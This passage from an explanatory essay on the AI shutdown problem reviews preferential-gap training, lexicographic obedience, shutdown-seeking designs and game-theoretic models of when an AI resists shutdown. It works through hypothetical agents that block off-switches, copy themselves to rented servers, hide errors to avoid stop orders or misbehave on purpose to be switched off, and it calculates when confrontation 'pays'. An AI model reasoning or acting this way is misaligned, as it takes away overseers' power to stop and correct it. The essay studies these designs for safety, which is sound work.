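This lack of preference is a *preferential gap*, which differs from indifference. If the agent were indifferent between three facts in a short run and three in a long run, adding a fourth fact to the long one would make it prefer the long run. With a preferential gap, the agent would still have no preference. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, an online essay, argues that the desired behaviour requires such gaps. Operators want an agent to spend resources on improving its results while the button is unpressed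 but none on changing whether someone presses it, and no complete ranking of outcomes fits both demands.

Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, POST makes an agent *neutral*, which means it never accepts a loss to shift probability between shorter and longer runs. An example adapted from his discussion of the essay shows what this rules out. An agent can earn 1 in the first step and, if it is still running, 2 in the second. Blocking the button takes up the whole first step.

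| Action | Total if it shuts down after step one | Total if it shuts down after step two |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 1 | 3 |
| Block the button | 0 | 2 |

Suppose the chance of an early shutdown is 90% if the agent leaves the button alone and 10% if it blocks the button. Leaving the button alone is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 on average, and blocking it is worth 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. An ordinary agent therefore blocks it. A neutral agent compares the two actions separately for each length of run, finds that blocking is worse by 1 in both cases, and leaves the button alone.

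One objection to agents with preferential gaps, known as *trammelling*, is that they might interfere with the button in both directions while keeping the overall probability of a press the same. For example, the firm's agent could arrange to be off on quiet days and to keep running on busy ones. It would shut down as often as before and get more done, but the manager would no longer decide when. In the discussion beneath the essay, Thornley replies that trammelling can turn a gap into a preference but cannot reverse a preference the agent already has. An agent that already ranks blocking the button below leaving it alone, as in the table, would continue to do so. This assumes that resistance always uses some of the agent's resources, such as time or computing power. An agent that could interfere without using any would not have that ranking, so trammelling could still lead it to interfere.

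*Towards shutdownable agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) tests a way of training for POST. It uses simple agents that collect coins on a grid, where one square delays shutdown, and two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The reward for a given result shrinks each time the agent repeats a run length, so the agent gets the most reward by varying the length and doing as well as it can within each.

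The language models learned this well. Before training, Qwen chose the longer run with an average probability of 0.995 and Llama with 0.789. After training, both probabilities were close to 0.5, and both models almost always chose the better of two runs of the same length.

Cullen and colleagues then tested the models on a kind of choice that was not in their training, in which they could accept a lower score at every run length to make a longer run more likely. A neutral agent would always refuse. Before training, Qwen accepted with an average probability of 0.62 and Llama with 0.42. Training roughly halved these figures, to 0.30 and 0.23. The share of prompts on which accepting was the most probable answer fell from more than half to 1% or less. A system that always gives its most probable answer would therefore rarely accept, but one that samples from its probabilities, as language models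 commonly do, would still accept about a quarter of the time.

Llama also became less likely to delay shutdown even when a delay would have improved its score at every run length, so it had learned something cruder than neutrality. The tests were multiple-choice questions about hypothetical runs, so they are weak evidence of how a capable agent would behave with real access to its off-switch.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that POST alone does not stop an agent from creating subagents that resist shutdown. They expect exact copies to inherit the agent's neutrality. The agent would have to run its own training process to make a subagent that resists, and a neutral agent would not sacrifice anything to keep that process secret.

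### Giving the stop command absolute priority

Designers can make an agent rank obedience to a stop command above everything else, instead of removing its preferences about shutdown. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, by Benavoli and colleagues, shows that no finite bonus for obeying is always large enough, because the number of tasks has no limit. If the bonus is 50 and each task is worth 10, an agent with one task obeys, but an agent with six tasks can gain 60 by ignoring the command. An infinite bonus makes the agent useless, because infinity plus 10 is no greater than infinity plus 2, so the agent can no longer tell good work from bad.

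Their solution is a *lexicographic* ranking, which works like the order of words in a dictionary. The agent compares options by obedience first and considers the tasks only to break ties. Each option can be written as a pair of numbers, where the first is 1 for obeying or 0 for disobeying and the second is the value of the work. Then (1, 2) beats (0, 1,000,000), and (1, 10) beats (1, 2). The first number has to depend on the command, because an agent that always scored shutdown at 1 would try to cause it. Shutting down therefore scores 1 if the manager has ordered it, and staying on scores 1 if she has not.

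*The Oversight Game* cites a 2025 proof by Nayebi that a lexicographic design can meet criteria for corrigibility even if the system has no uncertainty about what people want. Such a design could keep working after the system had learned all it could about human preferences, when it would no longer have the off-switch game's reason to defer.

The ranking is hard to learn from examples. Developers commonly train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. If the data don't record whether a stop command was in force, the system learns whichever preference is more common and tries to block or cause shutdowns regardless of the command. Benavoli and colleagues therefore recommend building in the ranking and learning only the value of the tasks. Developers can do this in a program that scores its options explicitly, but a language model has no such score to edit.

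Absolute priorities also cause trouble when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of a robot that ranks "do not kill" above all else and so refuses to drive to fetch coffee, because every drive carries some risk of a fatal accident. They consider a stop command easier to handle because its meaning is fairly clear and engineers can prepare for its effects, as when a qualified pilot is ready to take over from an autopilot.

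In their model, though, the agent's own action determines whether it shuts down. If its actions only changed the odds of shutdown, an agent ordered to keep running would prefer a 99.9999% chance of staying on to a 99.9998% chance, however much its work suffered. The firm's agent might spend all day renting backup servers and never send an email. Designers could tell it to treat such small differences as ties, but then obedience would no longer have absolute priority.

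The model also assumes that the agent cannot influence which command it receives. An agent that obeys scores 1 under either command, so its preference between them depends on its tasks, which give it reason to favour the command that lets it do more work. It might hide the wrong prices from the manager so that she doesn't tell it to stop, even though it would stop at once if she did.

### Systems whose goal is to be shut down

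A system could also have shutdown as its goal. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* summarises work by Martin and colleagues (2016), who described an agent whose reward is negative in every state except shutdown, where it is zero. If the agent knows its environment, it does best to shut down immediately. Such an agent is fairly safe but does no useful work.

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops a more useful version, related to one by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson. The system's primary goal is to shut itself down, and its secondary goal is to do the work its operators want done. The operators make shutdown difficult for the system to achieve. A system too weak to shut itself down does best by doing the work, while one strong enough to be dangerous should manage to shut itself down.

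Conitzer imagines two *sandboxes*, or restricted computing environments, one inside the other. The system works in the inner sandbox, and the shutdown button lies just outside it. Engineers make the outer sandbox as strong as they can, but they build the inner one so that any dangerous ability provides a quick way out. For example, they could set up a web page that triggers shutdown at the first visit. A system that gained unrestricted internet access would then use it to visit that page. The system has a reason to set off this alarm, whereas it might try to evade an ordinary one.

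He sketches a proof that developers using this method would never create a dangerous system, on four assumptions:

- For every dangerous level of ability, some lower level is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- Developers test a system between those two levels before they build a stronger one.
- That system escapes and presses the button at once.
- The developers then stop building stronger systems.

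Conitzer calls these assumptions strong and offers the proof mainly to show how much has to go right. The last assumption depends on people's restraint, because developers whose system keeps switching itself off may strengthen the inner sandbox until the system resumes its task.

The system might also pursue shutdown in harmful ways. It could delay its shutdown while it rearranges the world to ensure success, or launch other systems to make sure it stays off. It could waste time looking for a way to shut down, although Conitzer expects designers can make it give up after a short search. It might also work well for years and then find a way to shut down after people have come to depend on it.

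A shutdown-seeking system may also misbehave in order to be switched off, since operators normally shut down systems that misbehave. Suppose the wholesale firm promises to switch off its agent in the evening if it completes the day's orders. If the agent prefers an earlier shutdown, it would do better to send out two hundred wrong prices and be switched off by ten in the morning. The manager could refuse to switch off a misbehaving agent, but then she would be unable to use the shutdown when she most needed it. Conitzer's method is to make it easier for the agent to reach the button than to cause serious harm. This may work when the harm requires rare and dangerous abilities, but sending wrong prices takes no more skill than the agent's ordinary work.

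Thorstad leaves the ban on causing shutdown out of his statement of the problem. He does not assume it is undesirable for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

### Thorstad's objections and the replies to them

Thorstad also questions whether the theorems give much reason to expect resistance. He gives the example of his dog, which picks up something on a walk and prefers to eat it but, once told to drop it, prefers to obey and does so. Thorstad argues that Thornley's First Theorem describes only what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. A request is evidence that continuing would do harm, as in the off-switch game. An agent that respects human preferences may also object to defying a request as such, in which case the theorem doesn't apply to it. Thorstad says that predicting a catastrophe requires showing that agents will be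 badly confused about human preferences, or largely unconcerned with them, even after an emphatic warning.

He makes a different objection to *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023). The paper studies an agent in a situation unlike any in its training, where it can either shut down or move to a state that it can revisit. Suppose its learned goal gives a single reward of 5 for shutdown and 1 for each visit to the other state, with future visits discounted so that all the visits together are worth 4 immediate ones. Shutdown is then worth 5 and continuing is worth 4. If the two rewards are swapped, shutdown is worth 1 and continuing is worth 20. Every goal that favours shutdown has a swapped version that favours continuing, provided the agent gives enough weight to the future. But some goals favour continuing both before and after the swap,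 such as one with rewards of 3 for shutdown and 2 per visit. If training makes every such goal equally likely, the agent will probably avoid shutdown, and having more revisitable states makes this more likely.

Thorstad rejects the premise that these goals are equally likely, because training also shapes behaviour in unfamiliar situations. He writes that a model which has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a similar point about earlier theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues, arguing that an agent's behaviour under most rearrangements of its values tells us little about how it will act with the values it has.

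These objections weaken the theorems as forecasts, but the designs may still be useful as a safeguard. Thornley starts from the possibility that developers will fail to build systems that always do what people want. A system that reliably respected requests would not need his remedy, and neither he nor Thorstad estimates how often training will fail to produce such a system. Thorstad's reply also works best once someone has made a request, because an agent that hides its mistakes so that nobody asks it to stop gets no warning to learn from.

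Thorstad also objects that the remedies impose a *safety tax*, a loss of performance in exchange for safety. His example is POST. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run and two in a long one. An ordinary agent delays its shutdown and collects two, while a neutral agent chooses each length half the time and averages 1.5. If the long run offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would average 50.5. Cullen and colleagues nevertheless count both agents as fully useful, because they compare the coins an agent collects with the most it could have collected in a run of the length it chose.

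They acknowledge that total coins would be closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness, but they chose the other measure because an agent that maximised the total would prefer longer runs and might resist shutdown. By their measure, the coin-collecting agents trained for POST did 11% and 18% better in new environments than agents trained conventionally with the same two algorithms, and needed little or no extra training. This is evidence that POST need not make an agent worse at its work while it runs, but it doesn't answer Thorstad's objection about the value of running longer.

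A better reply is that someone else can decide how long the agent runs. If the wholesale firm needs its agent until midnight, the manager can extend the run, so the agent's lack of preference does no harm. Neutrality makes an agent less useful mainly for work that requires it to protect its own operation. A neutral agent will not give up anything to prevent a shutdown, whether accidental or deliberate, so an operator who uses it to monitor patients overnight must arrange the backup power and the restart after a crash.

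## Bargaining models: when a threat of shutdown deters and when it provokes

A system trained without any of these designs may still accept a stop if complying leaves it better off than resisting. Suppose the wholesale firm orders its agent to shut down, and the agent could try to evade the order by copying itself to a rented server. Let *q* be the chance that the attempt succeeds, *V* the value to the agent of staying free, *P* its payoff if the firm catches it, and *y* its payoff if it complies. Resisting pays when

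*q* × *V* + (1 − *q*) × *P* > *y*

To illustrate with invented numbers, let *V* be 100 and *P* be 0. If complying is worth 10, the agent gains by resisting whenever its chance of success is above 0.10. If complying is worth 40, the threshold rises to 0.40. If complying is worth nothing, the agent gains by resisting whenever it has any chance of success.

Unilateral stops, such as a block on creating new credentials, lower *q*, while cooperative terms, such as a promise to restart the agent after an inspection, raise *y*. Either can be enough alone, but using both protects the firm against its misjudgements. If the firm estimates the agent's chance of escape at 0.05 and the true figure is 0.15, the agent resists when complying is worth 10 to it but not when complying is worth 40.

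The firm could also threaten a harsher penalty. If *P* fell to −50 while compliance stayed at 10, the threshold would be 60/150, or 0.40, the same as with the better terms. This works only if the firm can impose something the agent ranks well below an ordinary shutdown.

### Threats and assurances

The economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote about nuclear deterrence, argued that a threat needs a matching assurance. The other side has no reason to comply unless it believes that it will be spared if it does.

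Suppose a firm threatens to delete an agent's saved state if it resists shutdown and promises to restart it if it complies. Deletion is worth 0 to the agent, a restart is worth 40, and successful resistance is worth 100. If the agent is sure the firm will keep its promise, it resists only when its chance of success is above 0.40. If it thinks the promise has an even chance of being kept, complying is worth 20 and the threshold falls to 0.20. If it expects deletion either way, the threshold is 0. Making the threat more convincing can therefore backfire, because evidence that the firm is willing to delete the agent may also make the agent doubt that it will be restarted if it complies.

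The promise would be more credible if an outside party held the saved copy. A record of past restarts would also make it more credible, if the agent knows of the record and trusts it.

### A standing risk of shutdown

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models a system that faces a threat of shutdown with no assurance. The system earns a reward of 1 at each step, after which humans shut it down permanently with probability *p*, however well it behaves. It can instead *confront* them, for example by disabling its off-switch. Confrontation always succeeds and permanently removes the risk, but the system incurs a penalty *C* and loses that step's reward. A reward one step later is worth γ times as much as a reward now, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1 and is higher for a more patient system.

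Cooperating is then worth 1/(1 − γ(1 − *p*)), and confronting is worth γ/(1 − γ) − *C*. The system gains by confronting if the cost is below

*C*\* = γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − *p*))

Saklakov's main example is a patient system (discount factor γ = 0.99) with a 1% chance of being shut down at each step. Cooperating is worth 50.25 steps of reward, and confronting is worth 99 before subtracting any losses from the conflict, so the system would accept losses of up to 48.75 to secure itself. With γ = 0.9 and a 10% chance of shutdown, the limit is only 3.74. With γ = 0.5 and a 50% chance of shutdown, the system would not confront even if there were no other losses, because it would give up the current step's reward for a future it barely values.

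Confrontation always succeeds in this model (*q* = 1), so better locks can affect the system's choice only by raising the cost of confrontation. If an attempt could fail and leave the system with nothing, the patient system would confront only if its chance of success were above about 0.51 at no cost, or about 0.71 at a cost of 20.

Raising the risk of shutdown makes the system more willing to fight. For the patient system, the formula gives a limit of about 90 if *p* is 10% instead of 1%, and if *p* is 0 the system has no reason to fight. The threat provokes the system because good behaviour does not reduce the risk of shutdown. A shutdown policy can deter only if systems that cooperate are clearly less likely to be shut down.

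The result also depends on the shutdown being permanent. If each shutdown instead suspended the patient system for a single step, with the same 1% probability, cooperating would be worth 99.01, slightly more than a costless confrontation. The system therefore has much less to gain from confrontation when people can reverse a stop, and usually do, than when the stop ends its operation.

Saklakov also claims that a system with no built-in aversion to harming humans will avoid shutdown under almost any reward function. This claim draws on theorems by Turner and colleagues, but Thorstad disputes the theorems' value as forecasts. The cost thresholds don't depend on this claim and hold for any system that values each step of operation equally and has no other concerns. Whether real systems resemble this is an open question. Another theorem states that an aligned system never confronts, which follows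 directly from the assumption that confrontation costs such a system more than it could ever gain.

### When each side expects the other to strike

People can anticipate a confrontation and act first. In Saklakov's two-sided game, humans either trust the system or shut it down pre-emptively, and the system either cooperates or fights. If the system would gain by fighting humans who trust it, they do better to shut it down first, so peace is not an equilibrium. Peace can be an equilibrium if the system would lose by fighting them. It can also be one if the system is exactly indifferent, because it would gain nothing by switching to fighting, so Saklakov goes too far in counting this case as conflict.

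Peace may also fail even when the system would be worse off fighting humans who trust it. If it expects them to strike anyway, and fighting back is better for it than being terminated, then both sides striking is also an equilibrium. Saklakov concludes that people must be able to see that a system has no motive to fight, and warns that working this out for a complex system may be computationally intractable.

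Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, describe a harsher situation, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does. They start from current law, which treats AI systems as the property of the companies that make them. A company would rather run a system whose goals overlap with its own by 80% than one whose goals overlap by 40%, so it has a reason to switch off or retrain even a partly misaligned system. A system that can reason about this will expect to be switched off or retrained. The company gets most of the benefit from the shutdown, but the risk of retaliation also falls on anyone the system expects to side with the company.

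Their baseline game gives each side two moves. For humans, "attack" covers shutdown, retraining and total control. For the AI, it covers anything that would keep humans from pursuing their goals. "Ignore" means leaving the other side alone. The payoffs are illustrative, with the AI's first:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

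If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is therefore the AI's dominant strategy and, because the payoffs are symmetric, the humans' too. In this *prisoner's dilemma*, both sides attack and get 1,000 each, though each would get 3,000 if neither attacked. Salib and Goldstein stress that only the order of the payoffs matters. They assume that a successful attacker gains the resources the other side would have used, that attacks destroy some of what the two sides are fighting over, that attacking is better than having to defend, and that mutual attack is the most destructive outcome.

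Salib and Goldstein argue that the usual legal answer to bad behaviour, imposing duties and punishing those who break them, would add little here, because an AI that already expects humans to disable it permanently has nothing more to lose. The same difficulty arises in criminal law when the penalty for a lesser crime is already death. In the first inequality, *y* and *P* are both 0, so any chance of success makes resistance worthwhile.

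This argument assumes that no penalty is worse than shutdown. But forcing a system to work against its own goal, a penalty Salib and Goldstein mention, might be worse. If a system valued that penalty at −50 and expected 0 from complying, it would need a one-in-three chance of success before resisting became worthwhile. But an operator known to impose such penalties would find it harder to convince a system that compliance is safe.

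Stronger safeguards do not end the dilemma if they weaken the AI's attack but not the humans'. Suppose they cut the AI's payoff from attacking alone to 2,500. The AI would then prefer to leave peaceful humans alone, but the humans would still gain by attacking, and the AI would still do better by fighting back than by giving in. If the payoff from attacking alone fell to 2,500 for both sides, peace would become an equilibrium, although mutual attack would remain one. If the safeguards made fighting back worse for the AI than giving in, with payoffs of −500 and 0 respectively, the AI would do best to submit. A threat of shutdown would then deter the AI without any assurance, but only because the safeguards would defeat resistance.

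Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other payoffs are possible and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to resolve. They propose raising the value of peace by giving AI systems contract and property rights.

A greater limitation for a question about shutdown is that the game has no move for an ordinary, reversible stop. Salib and Goldstein treat every attack as an attempt to disable the other side permanently because, they argue, half-measures invite retaliation. That assumption may fit a struggle between two sides that already expect the worst, but it doesn't fit a manager who halts an agent, corrects a price and restarts the agent. It would apply to her agent only if the agent could not tell a pause from a permanent shutdown, or did not believe her when she said which it was.

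### The settlements both sides would prefer to conflict

Most disputes do not end in violence, because fighting destroys some of what the two sides want. The political scientist James Fearon built a model of war around this fact in 1995. Powell restated and extended the model in his 2006 article *War as a Commitment Problem*.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that humans and an AI dispute resources worth 100. Humans would win a conflict with probability 0.7, and the winner would take everything, but fighting would cost each side 15. Conflict is worth 70 − 15 = 55 to the humans and 30 − 15 = 15 to the AI. The humans therefore prefer any share above 55 to fighting, and the AI prefers any share above 15, so both sides do better with any settlement that gives the AI between 15 and 45. The width of this *bargaining range*, 30, equals the combined cost of fighting.

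In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the model to AI systems with roughly human abilities and conflicting goals. He misstates the range by giving its upper end as the other side's payoff from war. If the sides are equally strong and war destroys 20% of the resources, his formula gives a single point, a share of 0.4, but the correct range is 0.4 to 0.6. His argument doesn't depend on this error. He identifies three reasons why humans and AI systems might fail to settle or limit a conflict: *information failures*, *power shifts* and *missing focal points*.

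Powell shows that indivisibility is not the real obstacle to a bargain, even over an off-switch, which seems to allow no middle ground because it either works or doesn't. The two sides could settle the matter by a draw that the humans win with probability 0.7. On average this gives the humans 70 and the AI 30, which is better for each than the 55 and 15 they expect from fighting. The obstacle is that whoever loses the draw has a reason to break the agreement, and nobody can enforce it.

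### Disagreement about who would win

A settlement can fail because the two sides disagree about their chances of winning. Suppose the humans put their chance at 0.9, while the AI puts its own at 0.6. The humans will not accept less than 90 − 15 = 75, and the AI will not accept less than 60 − 15 = 45. These minimums add up to 120, but there is only 100 to divide.

Goldstein expects such disagreement to be common. Nobody knows how to convert an AI system's test score into its chance of winning a conflict, and there are no earlier conflicts to learn from. Developers do not write a system's strategies, so they may not foresee what it will do in unfamiliar conditions. They also cannot easily predict which weapons would work against it. These difficulties would matter little if both sides reached the same estimate, but Goldstein gives reasons why they might not. An AI may analyse evidence differently,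 many people may assume it will always be docile, and both sides have an incentive to bluff.

In a dispute over a shutdown, the key estimate is the chance that the shutdown will work. The operator and the system may each know something the other does not. For example, the operator knows which backup controls exist, while the system may have found a forgotten credential. A public test of the controls could bring their estimates closer together, but it could also show the system what it has to evade.

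Goldstein recommends better measurement of AI capabilities. This would help if the dispute came from a mistaken estimate, but Powell shows that it might not be enough, because better information can also reveal that no agreement would hold. In his example, Britain became less willing to settle during 1939 because it grew more certain of Hitler's aims.

### Power shifts

An agreement may be impossible to keep if one side expects to become much stronger. Suppose the humans and the AI divide 100 this year and another 100 next year, and the winner of a conflict this year takes both amounts. Striking now is worth 0.7 × 200 − 15 = 125 to the humans. If they wait, the AI improves and the humans' chance of winning falls to 0.2. Conflict next year would then be worth 20 − 15 = 5 to the humans and 80 − 15 = 65 to the AI.

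Whether the humans strike depends on who will set next year's terms. If the AI will, it only needs to offer them 5 next year. Even if it gives them everything this year, peace is worth at most 105 to them, so they strike. But if the humans will set the terms, they can demand everything except what the AI would get by fighting, which leaves them 35 next year. Peace could then be worth up to 135 to them, and a settlement is possible.

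Powell uses the more favourable assumption to find the cases in which no credible offer could prevent conflict. If the human chance falls to 0.05 instead of 0.2, the AI can secure 80 by fighting next year, which leaves at most 20 for the humans. Peace is then worth at most 120 to them, so they strike now. The AI would rather promise them more than 20 next year than fight today, but once it is stronger it will have no reason to keep the promise.

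His general condition compares the increase in what the rising side can secure by fighting with the surplus that the two sides save by avoiding conflict, which is 30 here. The AI can secure 0.3 × 200 − 15 = 45 by fighting this year. A settlement exists if that amount will rise to 65, an increase of 20, but not if it will rise to 80, an increase of 35.

Goldstein gives three reasons to expect AI systems to gain power this way. Models improve predictably with more data and computing power, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI systems may speed up the research that improves them. Sudden gains are the most dangerous, because they leave less time to adjust and can exceed the surplus in one step. He therefore suggests limiting the growth of AI capabilities, and especially the use of AI systems to improve themselves.

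#### Planned improvements in shutdown powers

The same logic applies in reverse when people plan stronger means of shutdown. Suppose the developer announces that new hardware controls will cut the AI's chance of winning from 0.3 this year to 0 next year. Fighting now is worth 45 to the AI. Without the new controls, it could count on getting 15 next year, so 30 this year would be enough to keep it from fighting. The controls remove that 15, so the AI needs the full 45 this year.

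With this offer, the humans would keep 55 this year and 100 next year, for a total of 155, which is more than the 125 they expect from conflict. The announcement provokes resistance only if they keep offering 30. A developer that sees the new controls only as a safety gain may overlook the need to offer more.

Transferring resources in advance may not prevent a conflict when the future is long. In Powell's version with unlimited periods and patient players, the declining side fights if the fall in its chance of winning, multiplied by the share of resources that survives a conflict, exceeds the share that the conflict destroys. Suppose an AI's chance of winning will fall from 0.3 to 0. If a conflict destroys 10% of the resources, the AI fights, because 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 is more than 0.10. If the conflict destroys 30%, a settlement is possible, because 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 is less than 0.30.

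These examples favour installing shutdown powers before a system has any real chance of resisting them. A system with almost no chance of resisting loses almost nothing when the controls improve. If a system already has some power to resist, keeping the planned controls secret would remove its reason to act before they are installed, but controls it doesn't know about cannot deter it.

Goldstein observes that an agreement about an off-switch is an agreement to shift power. A system that accepts the switch has less leverage in every later dispute, so it may refuse terms that look generous today. Powell gives a comparable case, the Golan Heights in 1967, which were a source of military strength as well as the subject of the dispute.

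Fearon found, however, that such disputes need not end in war if each concession shifts power only slightly. The stronger side then asks for a little more each time, and the weaker side never quite gains by fighting. War becomes possible when one concession causes a jump in power. Powell argues that if war destroys a fixed fraction of the resources, the jump must be fairly large to make war possible. By this reasoning, an operator would do better to extend its control over a system in small steps than to demand a complete off-switch at once.

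#### The advantage of moving first

Giving the other side time to act can also shift power. Suppose the humans win with probability 0.9 if they strike first but only 0.5 if the AI does. Striking first is then worth 90 − 15 = 75 to the humans and 50 − 15 = 35 to the AI. These add up to 110, so any division of 100 leaves at least one side better off striking first. If the humans' chances were 0.8 and 0.6 instead, the figures would be 65 and 25, which add up to 90, and a settlement would be possible.

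A stop that works only if the operator acts first is therefore more dangerous than one that still works after the system has acted. If an administrator can revoke the agent's credentials only before it creates new ones, each side has a reason to hurry. Neither gains much by going first if she can cut off all of its servers at any time, so the firm has time to investigate.

#### The cost of keeping watch

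Even when power is stable, guarding against an attack may use up more resources than fighting. Suppose the humans and the AI divide 100 units in each of ten periods, and the humans must use 4 units per period to keep the AI from attacking. Ten periods of peace then use up 40 units, while a single conflict at the start would use up only 30 units across both sides, so no peaceful division leaves both better off than fighting.

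Powell's historical example is a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war. The equivalent for AI systems would be permanent monitoring so expensive that deleting the system looks cheaper. Unilateral stops that are cheap to maintain therefore reduce both the operator's reason to delete the system and the system's chance of success.

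### Missing focal points

Goldstein's third cause concerns how far a conflict goes once it has begun. He represents the choice between limited and total war as a *stag hunt*, a game in which each side does best to match the other. In his illustration, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if both fight without limits. A side that fights without limits against a restrained opponent gets 0.3, and the opponent gets 0. Mutual restraint and total war are therefore both equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do.

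Schelling argued that people coordinate in such games through *focal points*, options that stand out to everyone involved. Shorelines and the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons have served as limits in past wars because they are conspicuous and both sides can observe them. Goldstein doubts that humans and AI systems would have enough focal points. AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory for humans to spare in return for the same restraint, and their data centres may stand inside human cities.

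Goldstein suggests making up for this deliberately. One idea comes from the physicist Leo Szilard, who proposed in 1955 that states publish "price lists" of their responses to each hostile act. In Goldstein's version, each human city might be matched with a particular cluster of computers.

The distinction between shutdown and deletion might serve as a limit in smaller disputes. It is easy to state, and a system could reciprocate by not copying itself outside the operator's control. But each side would need to be able to check that the other was complying, which a system cannot do while it is switched off.

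### Where the models stop applying

These models treat "the AI" as one party that can make and keep an agreement. Salib and Goldstein defend this assumption for many copies with identical goals, which might act as a single decision-maker. Systems with different goals would be less able to fight together. Goldstein illustrates this with Schelling's example of a man with six bullets, who can hold off a mob of twenty if its members cannot coordinate. But when systems have different goals, a settlement with one would not bind the rest, and Saklakov conjectures that a single system with a motive to fight could draw the others into conflict.

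The human side is not unified either. Powell shows that a country's leaders may choose a war that would leave the country worse off if victory would help them stay in power. An AI company could face similar incentives. It might order a risky shutdown to protect its product while the public bears most of the danger, or refuse a necessary shutdown because the system earns money.

Bargaining also requires goals that last. A promise of resources next year is a weak incentive if the developer retrains the system before then, because the retrained system may have different goals. The first inequality likewise assumes that a system places stable values on staying free and on complying. A neutral agent like Thornley's doesn't rank shorter and longer runs in this way, and a system that has learned to obey a direct request, like Thorstad's dog, may never compare staying free with complying.

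The assumption about power limits the models' scope the most. Salib and Goldstein confine their analysis to "moderately powerful" systems, which have some chance of escaping human control but would risk a great deal by trying. They consider GPT-4, which its developer could turn off at once, too weak to bargain. At the other extreme, a system that could overpower humanity at little risk might need nothing from people. Goldstein likewise excludes very unequal contests, because the stronger side would lose almost nothing by fighting.

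The resist-or-comply inequality is more useful than a theory of war for a system as limited as the wholesale firm's agent. If the agent's permissions give it almost no chance of evading a stop, even modest terms make complying better for it than resisting, and the firm does not need to negotiate. The bargaining models become relevant as that chance grows, and then they apply to the firm's conduct as much as to the agent's.

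## Offers and rights proposed to make compliance worthwhile

In the resist-or-comply inequality, *y* is a system's payoff from complying. Proposals for raising it range from new legal rights to private deals between a developer and its model. Each needs to give the system a reason to believe that people will keep their side of the bargain.

### Why a right to survive may fail

The simplest offer would be a legal right not to be deleted or permanently switched off. Salib and Goldstein model this right and conclude that it would not reliably prevent conflict between humans and AI systems. An owner would face a penalty for destroying a system, but could still make it work around the clock or give almost all of its computers to a successor.

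In the baseline prisoner's dilemma, an AI that does nothing while humans attack gets 0, and the humans get 5,000. If the right moves 1,500 from the humans to the AI, an AI that obeys while humans exploit it gets 1,500, and the humans get 3,500. The AI obeys because fighting back would get it only 1,000, and the humans keep exploiting it because leaving it alone would get them only 3,000.

This peace depends on the exact payoffs. The transfer has to exceed 1,000, or the AI would rather fight. It also has to leave the humans more than 3,000, or they would rather leave the AI alone, and the AI would then gain by attacking them. If a one-sided attack is worth 5,000, any transfer between 1,000 and 2,000 works. If it is worth 3,999, no transfer works, because it would have to be both above 1,000 and below 999.

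The right is also hard to promise credibly. The humans lose whatever the AI gains from it, so they always have a reason to repeal it, and the more generous the right, the stronger their reason. An AI that expects repeal is better off fighting now. If the AI's power is growing, the humans also have a motive to strike early, as in Powell's model.

The objection assumes that humans lose as much from the right as the AI gains. Storing a halted system may cost its owner much less than survival is worth to the system. If the owner gave up 100 and the system gained 1,100, peace would hold even in the version with 3,999, because the humans would keep 3,899. The objection is therefore weaker against a promise to keep a copy than against a right to keep running.

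### Rights to contract, own property and sue

Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems some of the private-law rights that corporations already have. The most important is the right to make enforceable contracts. Without one, a buyer gains by taking the goods and not paying, and a seller gains by taking the money and not delivering. Each expects the other to cheat, so they don't trade, and each gets a payoff of 1 instead of the 3 that trade would have given them. If a court makes a cheat pay damages, the payoff from cheating is only 2, and both sides do better by keeping the contract.

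Salib and Goldstein have ordinary bargains in mind, such as an AI designing a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. Property rights would keep the AI's owner from confiscating that time. Tort rights, which allow a victim to sue for harm, would keep people from threatening to destroy the AI to get better terms. A contract between humans and AIs not to destroy each other would be worthless, though, because after a breach there might be no court left, or nobody to sue.

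Each exchange is worth 3 to each side, while a one-sided attack is worth 5,000 but ends all trade. After 1,667 exchanges, the total from trade passes 5,000. With the AI's payoff first, the game becomes:

| | Humans attack | Humans deliver |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI pays** | 0, 5,000 | more than 5,000, more than 5,000 |

Attacking is no longer a dominant strategy, and peaceful trade is an equilibrium. Mutual attack is still an equilibrium, as in the stag hunt, so each side has to trust the other. If trade is worth *X* to the AI, it is better off trading only if it thinks the chance that humans will also trade is above 1,000/(*X* − 4,000). That threshold is about 0.91 if *X* is 5,100, but only 0.1 if *X* is 14,000. Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from trade to be very large. They recommend granting the rights early, while AI systems are still weak,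 because giving up something humans could easily have kept is better evidence of their intentions than a promise.

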